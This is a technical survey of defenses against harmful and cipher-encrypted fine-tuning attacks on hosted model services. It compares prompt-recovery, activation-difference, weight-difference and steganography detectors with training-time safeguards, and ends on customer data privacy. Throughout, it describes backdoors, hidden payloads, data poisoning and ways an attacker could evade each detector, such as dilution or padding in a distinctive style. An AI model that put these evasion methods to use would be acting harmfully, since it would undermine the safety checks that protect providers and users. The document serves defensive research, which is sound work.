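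A short description could plausibly work in the subliminal case. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect operates through a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations. A dataset that teaches many unrelated things would be harder to sum up in one instruction.

### How SALVE searches for the prompt

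There are too many possible prompts to try them all, and changing one word at a time tends to produce gibberish. SALVE therefore begins with a soft prompt. A model converts each word fragment it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a soft prompt can use any numbers, not just the embeddings of real word fragments. SALVE puts 128 such lists where the system prompt would go and adjusts them to make the answers in the dataset as likely as possible, using gradient descent, the same procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training.

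The soft prompt fits the data well, but people cannot read it. SALVE keeps it in place and asks the same model to repeat its system prompt word for word. The model often puts the soft prompt into readable sentences, but it may instead give a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant or repeat the question.

To make this step more reliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time with a beam search, which keeps several partial prompts in play. In each round it:

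1. takes the four best partial prompts so far and samples 16 possible next sentences for each;
2. tries each of the 64 results as the system prompt and measures the loss on 256 examples from the dataset;
3. keeps the four with the lowest loss.

After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the lowest-loss prompt found at any stage. The search works because the loss of the first few sentences usually predicts the loss of the full prompt well.

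### Results on subliminal data

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and four datasets of 10,000 number lists each. A teacher model prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls generated each dataset, with a different animal for each. The researchers ran SALVE five times on each dataset, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. When they gave these prompts to the original model, it named the animal as its favorite 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the teacher's own prompt and 5% under the default one.

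Seven established prompt-search methods never named the animal in 20 attempts. LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, named it 7 times. In one of the seven methods that failed, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts over many rounds, so an auditing agent that only reads the file would probably miss this kind of signal too.

The beam search added little here, because sampling many complete prompts and keeping the best one also succeeded 18 times. It helped more when the researchers gave the teacher its trait by changing its activations directly instead of with a prompt. SALVE then named the animal in 22 of 108 runs, compared with 9 for simple sampling. In about a third of the runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected a different prompt. Hu and colleagues think a more generic prompt may have fit the numbers better.

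SALVE also works on diluted data. When the researchers replaced some of the number lists with unrelated ones, SALVE could still name the animal until roughly the point where the data stopped changing a student's preference. This is useful against an attacker who hides harmful examples among harmless ones.

### The test on encrypted attacks

An appendix reports tests of SALVE on encrypted attacks against Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-31B, using four ciphers and four runs for each combination of cipher and model. Three of the ciphers produce visibly encoded text, and the fourth is EndSpeak. A language model sorted the recovered prompts into those that give explicit harmful instructions, those that otherwise refer to a harmful topic, and generic ones. For every combination, at least one of the four runs produced a prompt in one of the two harmful categories.

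In these experiments, however, SALVE started from a model that had already learned the cipher from harmless examples, and it searched for a prompt that explained only the harmful part of the data. As a control, the researchers ran the same search from the original model, to which the encoded text should look like noise.

| Search starts from | Encoded data | Recovered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the cipher | Harmful | At least one of four refers to harm, for every cipher and model |
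| Original model | Harmful | Generic in all but one case |
| Model that knows the cipher | Harmless | Not tested |

The control is good evidence that SALVE draws on the content of the encoded text rather than its appearance. It also shows that a provider would miss nearly all of these attacks without a model that can decode the cipher.

If the customer taught the cipher in one job and then trained the resulting model on harmful examples in another, the provider might have what SALVE needs, which is the first job's model and the second job's file. If a single file contains both the cipher examples and the harmful ones, the provider would have to separate them first. The checkpoints that hosted services save don't help, because each is saved after a full pass over the file and has already been trained on both. The finished model is unlikely to work either, because it already predicts the harmful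 answers well, so a prompt could improve its predictions very little.

Gemma's results are weaker than Qwen's. Many of Gemma's recovered prompts were safety statements about refusing harmful requests, and these counted as references to harmful topics. Hu and colleagues suggest Gemma's safety training influences how it puts the soft prompt into words. A reviewer could still take such a statement as a clue, but it describes nearly the opposite of what the data teaches.

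### False alarms, cost and evasion with SALVE

The untested row in the table, harmless encoded text, matters most for false positives, because an honest customer with a private shorthand would upload such data. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with plain-text preference data, which covered one ordinary dataset and no unusual but harmless data. On random selections from that public collection, SALVE almost always recovered generic prompts, from which an auditing model could not guess either of the harmful traits in the study.

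Some legitimate data would probably cause alarms. The customers whose violence-classifier and film-dialogue files Microsoft rejected might get prompts that mention violence. A customer who adds refusal examples to keep a model safe might also trigger an alarm, since the sorting rules count refusals and warnings as references to harm. Repeated runs would make false alarms more likely. If each run on a legitimate job had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a provider that ran the test four times and flagged a job after any alarm would wrongly flag about 19% of legitimate jobs.

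SALVE needs no preparation for each original model, but it takes much more computation per job than an introspection adapter. In the main test, it made four passes over the dataset to fit the soft prompt. The beam search can then score up to 768 candidate prompts on 256 examples each, or nearly 200,000 examples in total. That equals about 20 more passes over a dataset of 10,000 examples, although scoring takes less computation than training. On a job of that size, the check could take about as much computation as the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect a smaller search to be enough in the easier cases.

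The researchers did not test an adaptive attacker. SALVE's main weakness is probably that it returns a single prompt, which may capture only the most noticeable effect of the data. The unrelated numbers in the dilution experiment had no strong character, but an attacker could add harmless examples in a very distinctive style, and the best single prompt might then describe that style. As a possible remedy, the researchers suggest dividing a dataset into parts and recovering a prompt for each.

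### What each method has to read

| | Introspection adapter | SAR | SALVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the fine-tuned model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the customer's dataset | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest use | After training | After training | Before training |
| Preparation for each original model | Hundreds of fine-tuned copies | Small | None |
| Work per job | About 100 answers and a summary | A short training run | Fitting a soft prompt and a long search |

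A provider can run SALVE as soon as a customer uploads a file, so it could reject a job before paying for the training. An introspection adapter requires the finished model, but it can detect the combined effect of several jobs, including earlier ones whose files the provider never compared. The adapter is also the only one of the three that a provider could still use after deleting a customer's training data.

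Because all three methods produce some false descriptions, a provider would do better to use them as leads for an auditing agent or a human reviewer than as grounds for rejecting a job. A prompt from SALVE is fairly easy to follow up, since the reviewer can give it to the original model and compare the result with the fine-tuned model's behavior. For an encrypted attack, that comparison has to use the attacker's encoding.

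## Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning

A provider has both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so it can run the same text through each and measure how much the activations differ. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses this difference to score fine-tuned models without the labeled examples of harm that a probe needs. It reports tests on harmful medical advice in plain English but no results on encrypted attacks. Shenoy and colleagues tested another method, introspection adapters, on nine encrypted models.

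### Activations that shift before answers do

CANARY assumes that a little harmful training data changes a model's activations before it visibly changes the model's answers. If so, a provider could catch a harmfully fine-tuned model even if it passes every test question.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical advice, with the harmful share ranging from 1% to 20%. CANARY's score was already raised at 1%. The comparison method, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs, did not raise the rate of harmful answers above 5% when the harmful share was below 7.5%. But the output test used only 30 prompts, and a model that answers 3% of prompts harmfully would give no harmful answers in about 40% of such tests.

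*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers separate support from models that became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers. An internal signal linked to a "toxic persona" appeared when 5% of the training data was incorrect, although tests of the models' answers showed no misalignment at that level.

An encrypted attack stays hidden because its harmful data is encoded, not because that data is a small share of the training set. CANARY could detect such an attack only if training on encoded text changed the model's activations on whatever text the provider uses for the comparison.

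### What a sparse autoencoder does

A model's activations are hard to interpret because each number plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations, each v is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength. An encoder calculates the strengths, keeps the few largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the remaining strengths. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent something recognizable, such as a topic or a type of formatting.

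Parekh trained an SAE on the original model's activations at a middle layer. It accounted for 74% to 88% of their variation, depending on the model.

Fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as the meaning of its answers. To separate the two, Parekh exaggerated the difference between the original and fine-tuned models and measured how each feature responded. Features that are strong on most text and track formatting, punctuation and tone became three to six times weaker. Features that are normally close to zero, which Parekh interprets as representing meaning, became 15 to 96 times stronger. CANARY discards the features that weaken most. Because it sorts features by their response, an unusual but harmless data format might get through the filter and be treated as a change in meaning.

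### Scoring one job

For the appliance company's support assistant, the calculation would go as follows:

1. The provider picks 10 to 30 prompts typical of the customer's field and runs them through both models.
2. For each prompt, it takes the last token's activations at one layer and subtracts the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, giving Δh.
3. It encodes Δh with the SAE, sets the style features to zero and decodes the result.
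4. It squares the numbers in the decoded list and adds them up to get the prompt's score, then averages the scores over all prompts.
5. It flags the model if the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for models trained on clean data.

The table shows invented numbers for one prompt. The feature directions are assumed to be perpendicular and to have length one, so the score is the sum of the squared strengths.

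| Change in feature | Honest job | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists (style) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Kitchen products | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous advice | 0 | 1.5 |
| Score without the filter | 9.16 | 11.41 |
| Score with the filter | 0.16 | 2.41 |

The attack scores only 25% higher than the honest job without the filter, but 15 times as high with it. If clean jobs averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold would be 0.8, and only the attack would exceed it.

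Step 5 would be the hardest to carry out in a commercial service, because the clean models have to resemble the customer's. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a harmless model from the same domain for its comparison, so that shifts caused by the domain alone cancel out. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make AI agents take hidden actions, compares each poisoned model with one trained on the same data without the poisoned half. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from the original model's than the clean models' had. Activations distinguished the two at 8 billion parameters but barely at 4 billion. A provider has no matching clean model for an unfamiliar customer's dataset, and would have to use models from past jobs in the same field.

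### Results for flagging a model

Parekh's main model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. CANARY's AUROC on it was 1.000 at every share of harmful data. With 1% harmful data, the two-standard-deviation threshold caught every contaminated model, with a false positive rate below 2.5%. That rate follows from the threshold if clean scores are normally distributed, so it is not a count of honest jobs wrongly flagged. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, which suggests that CANARY doesn't respond to just any change.

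Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. With 1% harmful data, contaminated models scored 3.28 standard deviations above clean ones. If the scores were normally distributed, as Parekh assumes elsewhere in the paper, that gap would give an AUROC of about 0.99 and a detection rate of about 90%. The gap also grew little with more harmful data, reaching only 3.67 at 20%, although Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the share of harmful data. Perhaps the signal levels off at a very small share, or perhaps something besides the harmful data distinguishes the clean runs from the contaminated ones.

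The abstract claims an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination across four models, but the detailed results are weaker. At 5% contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the models but only about 0.82 for the fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B, because the scores of its clean versions varied so much. The largest model tested has 2 billion parameters.

The most worrying result for a provider is that AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 with a rank-4 LoRA adapter. Parekh treats LoRA as a way for an attacker to evade detection, but Microsoft uses it for ordinary customers' jobs. Under the same assumption of normality, the threshold would catch only about 30% of attacks at an AUROC of 0.85.

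In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret phrase switches on. With the phrase present, a model trained with a rank-8 LoRA adapter complied with 73% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for full fine-tuning. This is some evidence against Parekh's claim that LoRA is self-defeating for an attacker because it also limits how much harm the model can learn.

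Parekh also tested two ways to evade detection. Rewriting the harmful advice in bland clinical language, which a customer could do with uploaded data alone, left AUROC at 1.000. Adding noise to the training updates lowered AUROC to 0.95 at worst, but a customer of a hosted service cannot add this noise.

### Flagging a single prompt

CANARY's score for a single prompt can also indicate whether that prompt is harmful. Parekh tested this separately on a mix of harmful prompts, harmless prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals.

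| Method | Needs labeled examples? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the unfiltered difference | No | 0.88 |
| Largest changes, without an SAE | No | 0.88 |
| Difference in next-word probabilities | No | 0.96 |
| CANARY | No | 0.96 |
| Refusal direction | Yes | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 1.00 |

CANARY performs only as well as directly comparing the two models' next-word probabilities, which doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. A provider that has labeled examples would do better with a probe. Parekh did not test either baseline at flagging whole models, so comparing probabilities might work just as well as CANARY for that task.

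An auditing agent could also use the SAE's scores to choose its questions. In Parekh's tests, the prompts with the highest scores drew harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for those with middling scores. Switching off the SAE features that had grown most cut harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

### Whether CANARY would work on an encrypted attack

The provider would first have to choose the text for the comparison, and plain-English prompts may reveal little. The random-token experiment is weak evidence of this problem. A cipher also looks like noise to the original model, but random tokens, unlike a cipher, contain nothing to learn.

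The provider could use the customer's own encoded examples instead. The fine-tuned model can decode them and the original cannot, so the activations should differ greatly. The SAE might still miss the harmful part of that difference, because an SAE has no feature for a behavior that its training data lacks (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). CANARY would therefore work only if the model represents a decoded request with mostly the same features as a plain one. This is plausible, because the probe that He and colleagues trained on the original model still worked after the model learned a cipher.

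False positives would be harder to avoid. Fine-tuning on an honest customer's private shorthand would also change the activations a lot, and the provider is unlikely to have a clean model trained on that shorthand to compare against.

### Detecting a hidden payload

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take a secret from the user's prompt and hide it in the wording of an ordinary-looking answer, where an accomplice can recover it. The researchers put known secrets in the test prompts, so they could check directly whether the model was carrying them.

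Their detectors measure how well the secret can be reconstructed from the activations. At several layers, the researchers fit a linear model (ridge regression) and a small neural network to predict a numerical representation of the secret. They score the predictions on new prompts by their similarity to the true values, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). They repeat the process on the original model to find the range that covers 95% of its results.

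A detector flags the fine-tuned model only if its score falls outside this range at every layer tested. Suppose the original model's range is 0.10 to 0.15 at each of three layers. A model that scores 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 is flagged, but one that scores 0.40, 0.30 and 0.14 is not. The researchers chose this strict rule to avoid accusing innocent customers. However, they set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate by refitting the detectors on the original model, so the false positive rate for models fine-tuned by honest customers is unknown.

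Each detector caught four of five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and together they caught all five. Westphal and colleagues fit the detectors separately to each model, but found that someone who controls the training can still produce models that evade both. They restored detection by rewriting the test prompts to follow a single sentence pattern in which only the topic words varied. This removes much of the variation in wording that can mask a secret. Both detectors then separated all five evasive models from the originals.

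The study cites cipher attacks but does not test them. To apply the method to one, the provider would have to know the plain meaning of an encoded request in order to look for it in the activations, so someone would first have to break the code. An auditing agent that had done so could supply matching pairs of plain and encoded text. A customer who can only upload data could not carry out the evasion, because it involves changing the training objective.

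### Reading the difference without a harm score

Other methods are meant to describe what fine-tuning changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) aims to answer any plain-language question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its original. Its tests focus on simple changes that a single answer can cover, whereas an encrypted attack trains a model both to use a code and to comply with harmful requests.

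Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training on a narrow subject leaves a trace in a model's activations even when it reads unrelated text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They ran 10,000 samples of web text through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which pulled its answers toward the training subject. Given these words and answers, plus five test prompts, an agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. Without the activation differences, it identified 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent also succeeded on a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

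None of the 33 models came from an encrypted attack. The result would carry over only if the trace reflected the harmful content, but as with SAR, it might reflect the encoding instead. A customer could also weaken the trace by adding unrelated text to the training data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount, the agents could on average name the broad topic at best. In one of three models, even a small amount of added text made the intended training less effective. Broad chat training also leaves little or no trace, so a provider can't treat the absence of a trace as suspicious.

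Zhong and Raghunathan compare weights instead. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the model's output changed most. They monitor the model in use and flag any request whose activations along these directions fall outside the normal range. In nine tests on backdoored models, the method caught 93% to 100% of requests containing the secret phrase, with a false positive rate below 1%.

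Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test encrypted attacks, but an encoded request switches on a hidden behavior, as a secret phrase does. The method could work if learning the code causes some of the largest weight changes. The provider would have to establish the normal range from other traffic, since an attacker's encoded requests would otherwise count as normal. It would also have to act on the first flag, because the method widens the range after each one. A customer might evade the method with data alone, by adding so much legitimate material that the harmful change is no longer among the largest. Petrowitsch and colleagues raise this possibility about their own tests, in which the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the data.

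Those tests compared weight, activation and output methods on Qwen3.5-4B. Each method ranks about 72,600 words and word fragments by how strongly the difference between the models points to them. The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word for a model with a backdoor that makes it talk about whales.

| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
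| Unmodified | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered to hide from activation and output methods | 1 | 368 | Over 8,500 |
| Altered to hide from weight methods | 101 | 2 | 1 |

No method withstood both alterations, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining weight-based methods with the others. Both alterations require control over the training objective or the weights, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

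The study includes no encrypted attack. The closest case is a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, where the words that would reveal the backdoor relate to refusal. With LoRA fine-tuning, those words ranked just as high for a harmless control model trained to refuse the same requests. A provider reading the ranked words could therefore mistake a customer who added refusal examples for an attacker.

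## Changing the training process to preserve refusals

A provider may not have to identify attacks or attackers if it can train customers' models so that harmful examples have little effect. Honest customers still get a model, and the same defenses can also reduce accidental loss of refusals.

Before any customer's data arrives, the provider can make the original model harder to corrupt and then use that model for all later jobs. While a job runs, the provider can change the training objective, give suspicious examples less weight or mix in refusals. After training, it can repair the fine-tuned model. Recent papers often compare their methods with two older ones, Booster and Lisa. Booster prepares the original model by simulating a step of harmful training, and Lisa alternates between the customer's data and refusal examples during the job.

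Most of these papers report a harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to harmful requests that an automated classifier flags. They use different classifiers and requests, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### How Antibody works

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) prepares the original model and also changes each customer's training run. The provider needs two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful requests with refusals and the other pairing the same requests with compliant answers.

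In the preparation stage, the provider trains the original model to minimize

L_align + λ L_sharp + μ L_refusal

L_align is the ordinary loss on the refusals. L_sharp measures how much a small amount of harmful training could achieve:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ

Here θ is the model's current weights and L_harm is its average loss on the compliant answers. If L_harm is 5.0 and the most damaging small change to the weights would lower it to 4.2, L_sharp is 0.8. If a change of the same size could lower L_harm only to 4.9 after preparation, L_sharp would be 0.1. For a small ρ, L_sharp is roughly ρ times the size of the gradient of L_harm, and the gradient determines how much each example changes the weights during training. Harmful examples therefore change the weights less when L_sharp is low.

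A model that already gave harmful answers would also have a low L_sharp, because it would have little left to learn from them. L_align rules out this solution by requiring the model to refuse. The method recalculates λ at every step, setting it to zero when refusal training already lowers L_sharp enough, and otherwise making it just large enough to make up the difference.

For L_refusal, the provider simulates one step of harmful training and trains the model to prefer a refusal even after that step. This supports the second stage, which relies on the model's tendency to refuse.

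In the second stage, the provider trains on the customer's file in small batches, as usual, but gives the examples different weights. For each example, it compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a stock refusal:

R = p(customer's answer | request) / p(refusal | request)

An example's weight is its R divided by the sum of R over the batch. (The full formula also has a temperature, which the researchers set to 1.) Suppose a batch contains three kitchen-appliance questions with R = 8 and one harmful request with R = 0.1. The harmful request gets a weight of 0.1/24.1, or 0.4%, instead of the 25% it would get in ordinary training. The provider recalculates the weights as the model learns the customer's task, so the kitchen examples should keep their larger weights.

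However, the weights in each batch always add up to 1. If all four examples were harmful with R = 0.1, each would get 25%, as in ordinary training, and only the preparation stage would offer any protection.

### Antibody's results

In the main test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on files in which a fifth of the examples were harmful.

| Customer's task | Harmful score, ordinary training | Harmful score, Antibody | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, Antibody |
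|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| News topics | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| School mathematics | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

On the mathematics task, preparing the model with L_sharp lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Weighting the examples brought it down to 4.4%, and adding L_refusal brought it to 1.2%. The score stayed below 1.5% even when a quarter of the file was harmful, the largest share tested.

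Antibody did much worse on general instructions, where Lisa reached a harmful score of 11.4%. Everyday requests may resemble harmful ones more closely than film reviews do, which would make the weights less effective. That run also made five times as many passes over the data as the others, and the researchers ran it only once. Still, this task is probably the closest of the four to a customer's chatbot, so the average harmful score of 7.0% could understate the risk to a hosted service.

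### A penalty on attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct much of their attention to one token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Surgery* that the sink's strength differs between harmful answers and refusals, and that harmful training shifts more heads toward a stronger sink on harmful answers.

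Their defense adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, d)

For each head, d is the average attention to the sink on harmful answers minus the average on refusals. A head with averages of 0.6 and 0.5 adds 0.1 to the sum, while one with averages of 0.4 and 0.7 adds nothing because its d is negative. The provider calculates d on its own examples, so it does not have to decide which of the customer's examples are harmful.

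Surgery lowered the average harmful score on Llama-3-8B from about 23% to 8.4% when up to a fifth of the file was harmful. The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. Liu and colleagues say that switching off the heads with positive d makes the model less harmful, but they state the reverse in one sentence of their paper, apparently by mistake.

### Harmful text inside harmless examples

An attacker can also place readable harmful text inside otherwise useful training examples. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that two content classifiers blocked examples substantially less often when the harmful text was hidden this way. Giving a whole example less weight would also reduce training on its useful part, so the paper's defense, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), works on individual tokens.

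The provider keeps two reference models, one that refuses harmful requests and one that it has deliberately trained on harmful data. For each token in the customer's answers, let p be the probability that the safe model gives it and n the probability that the harmful model gives it. At the settings the researchers used, their formula multiplies the usual training update by approximately

min(1, 2p / (p + n))

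If both models give a token a probability of 0.4, the model learns it normally. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the harmful model 0.49, the update shrinks to 4% of its usual size.

DR-SFT's results vary widely. With harmful text inside mathematics examples, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.2% to 1.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but left it at 33.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, down from 81.2%. With harmful text inside dialogue summaries, Gemma-3-4B gave harmful answers 75.4% of the time after DR-SFT, compared with 90.0% after ordinary training.

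### Repair after training

*SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the customer's training run unchanged and repairs the model afterward. To choose which layers to repair, it scales the weights of one layer of the original model at a time, up and down by 10% or 20%, and counts how often the model refuses a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. It selects the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the layer that most reduces them, then trains a small LoRA adapter on those two layers using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers.

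The provider then switches the repair adapter on only for suspicious requests. It compares each request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and treats the request as suspicious if they are closer on average to those of the harmful prompts.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SLDR cut the average harmful score from 11.5% to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy. When every training example was harmful, the score was 0.2% with SLDR and 36.7% without a defense. The choice of layers seems to matter less than the repair. On Mistral-7B, repairing the selected pair lowered the score from 49.4% to 0.1%, and repairing the other layers instead lowered it to 0.2%.

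Routing requests this way matters to honest customers. In one test on news topics, accuracy was 84.3% with routing and 72.7% with the adapter always on. Routing also means that SLDR must detect each harmful request when it arrives, because the unrepaired model answers any that the router misses.

### Whether the defenses would work on encoded data

All four methods use plain-text harmful requests or answers that the provider already has. They differ in where they must detect harm in the customer's data or requests.

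| Defense | Must recognize harm in the uploaded file | Must recognize harmful requests in use |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody, preparation | No | No |
| Antibody, weighting | Yes | No |
| Surgery | No | No |
| DR-SFT | Yes | No |
| SLDR | No | Yes |

None of the four papers includes encoded training data in its main experiments, so their harmful scores do not measure how well the methods resist encrypted attacks. The methods' mechanisms give some idea of how they might perform.

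DR-SFT would probably fail on encoded training data unless the provider first worked out how to decode it. Text in an unfamiliar cipher looks like noise to both reference models, so they would not disagree consistently about which tokens are harmful. If the attacker hid the content in ordinary-looking text, both models would treat it as ordinary text. An and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the method may miss types of harm that the harmful reference model's training data does not cover.

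Antibody's weights are harder to predict because they come from the model in training, which gradually learns the code. At first, an encoded answer is probably much less likely than a stock refusal, so an encoded example in a batch of ordinary ones would get little weight. The same could happen to an honest customer's protein data. Once the model can decode the requests, it might start to favor refusals, or it might assign higher probability to the encoded answers, which would give them more weight. If nearly all of the file is encoded, the weights may make little difference.

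Surgery and Antibody's preparation stage don't require reading the file, but they depend on encoded harmful training affecting the model in much the same way as plain harmful training. This is possible, since He and colleagues' probe detected harm in encoded text after a model learned the cipher. However, Surgery measures the attention sink on the provider's plain-text examples, so its penalty might stay near zero if the model still refuses in plain English.

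SLDR's repair and router both have the same difficulty. Training a model on more plain-English refusals may change little if it already refuses in plain English. The nearest available test used harmful requests translated into Zulu, a language for which models have relatively little safety training. SLDR lowered the harmful score only from 66.8% to 61.5%. The fine-tuning data was still readable, so the result does not show what would happen after a model had been trained on a code. Zhang and colleagues suggest strengthening the router against unfamiliar inputs like the Zulu requests.

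Even for plain text, the tests may overstate how well the defenses work. The experiments on Antibody, Surgery and SLDR took the provider's and attacker's harmful examples from versions of BeaverTails, a public collection. A real attacker's examples could differ much more from the provider's. Nguyen and colleagues found that the defense, attack and test sets shared examples in versions used in earlier work, so they built sets that didn't overlap. Liu and colleagues used one of the earlier versions, so Surgery's defense data may have included some of the attacker's examples.

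Limited evidence suggests that the defenses also work on other plain-text harm. When Nguyen and colleagues added 100 harmful examples from a different collection, Antibody still ranked most of them below the harmless ones. SLDR and Surgery also lowered harmful scores on test requests from other collections. Testing the defenses on the encrypted attacks in CIFR would be more useful to a provider worried about codes.

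### Longer training and control of the weights

Protection built into a model can wear away with further training. A May 2026 study of durability surveyed fifteen defenses and tested six. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. None of the six defenses fully prevented the damage, though they could still have slowed it.

The study concerns attackers who hold the model's weights. They can train for as long as they like, choose the size of each update and start again from a saved copy if an attempt fails. They can also skip any defense that requires changes during or after training. A customer of a hosted service can do these things only if the provider allows it.

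A provider can limit how far training moves the model. If each update changes the weights by a distance of at most s, then N updates move them by at most N × s. Capping both s and N keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the original, where the preparation is more likely to work. Booster protects only the original model, and in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, its harmful score rose from 1.6% to 44.5% when the file contained five times as many examples but the same share of harmful ones.

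Antibody was more robust to longer training. Its harmful score stayed below 10% with ten times as many passes over the data, but began to rise significantly at ten times the usual learning rate. A provider using Antibody would therefore need to cap the learning rate as well as the length of training.

Tight limits on training can stop honest customers from getting a useful model. With Surgery, cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the harmful score from 8.9% to 1.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 68.5% to 19.4%. The provider also has to count training across jobs, because several short jobs that build on one another could add up to a long one.

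### The cost to honest customers

The best way to judge how much a defense hurts honest customers is to test it on files without harmful examples. The next table compares ordinary training with each defense on such files.

| Defense | Model and task | Task score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 12.2% → 15.8% | 2.1% → 1.0% |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 67.2% → 69.4% | 15.1% → 5.5% |
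| SLDR | Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | 92.4% → 92.1% | 1.6% → 0.1% |
| DR-SFT | Gemma-3-4B, dialogue summaries | 50.7 → 47.5 | 24.8% → 13.6% |

All four defenses reduced harmful answers even though the files contained no attack. Antibody and Surgery also improved accuracy in these tests, while DR-SFT lowered the summary score by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three models An and colleagues tested.

Antibody adds the most computation of the methods here with published times. Preparing Llama-2-7B took 5.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.0 hour for ordinary refusal training. The provider does this only once per original model, but each customer's job also took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, or 77% longer. If prices rose in proportion to training time, Antibody would add about $92 to a $120 job, compared with about $1 for a basic audit.

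Surgery requires less computation, increasing training time from 0.19 to 0.24 hours. SLDR adds a short training run on 100 examples and a check on every request. DR-SFT requires the provider to train a harmful reference model and calculate both reference models' probabilities for the customer's data.

These tests cover common tasks with readable data, so they do not show the effect on customers whose legitimate files look unusual or harmful. Antibody might give little weight to the violent examples that Ayala's organization needed for its classifier. The organization would then receive a weaker model and, unlike with Microsoft's upload check, no error message. A provider could reduce this problem by telling customers how many of their examples received very little weight.

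## What providers may read, keep and review in customers' training data

To detect an encrypted attack, a provider generally has to read the customer's training file, query the fine-tuned model or monitor the model in use. Contracts and data protection law limit all three. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all run automated checks on at least some training files. Harder questions arise when a check flags a file and someone may need to read it, keep it for longer or show it to an outsider.

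### Why customers want limits

A hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft discharge letters might train it on thousands of old letters containing patients' names, diagnoses and medications. The hospital has a duty to keep these confidential, and its patients probably never expected a software company's employees to read them. A bank that trains a model on notes from fraud investigations has a similar duty to its account holders. It also has a practical reason to keep the notes secret, because a criminal could learn from them which transactions attract attention.

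Deleting a training file does not necessarily remove its contents from the model. *Encryption of custom models*, in the AWS documentation for Amazon Bedrock, warns that a fine-tuned model can reproduce some of its training data in its answers. Amazon therefore advises customers whose data must stay private to filter out confidential information before training. If a provider uses an auditing agent to test a hospital's model, the agent could also receive a patient's details in reply and copy them into its report.

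Some contracts allow hospitals to use hosted fine-tuning for patient data. OpenAI lists file uploads and fine-tuning jobs as eligible services under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, even where it retains the data. The customer must first sign a healthcare addendum and get approval for one of OpenAI's restricted monitoring arrangements.

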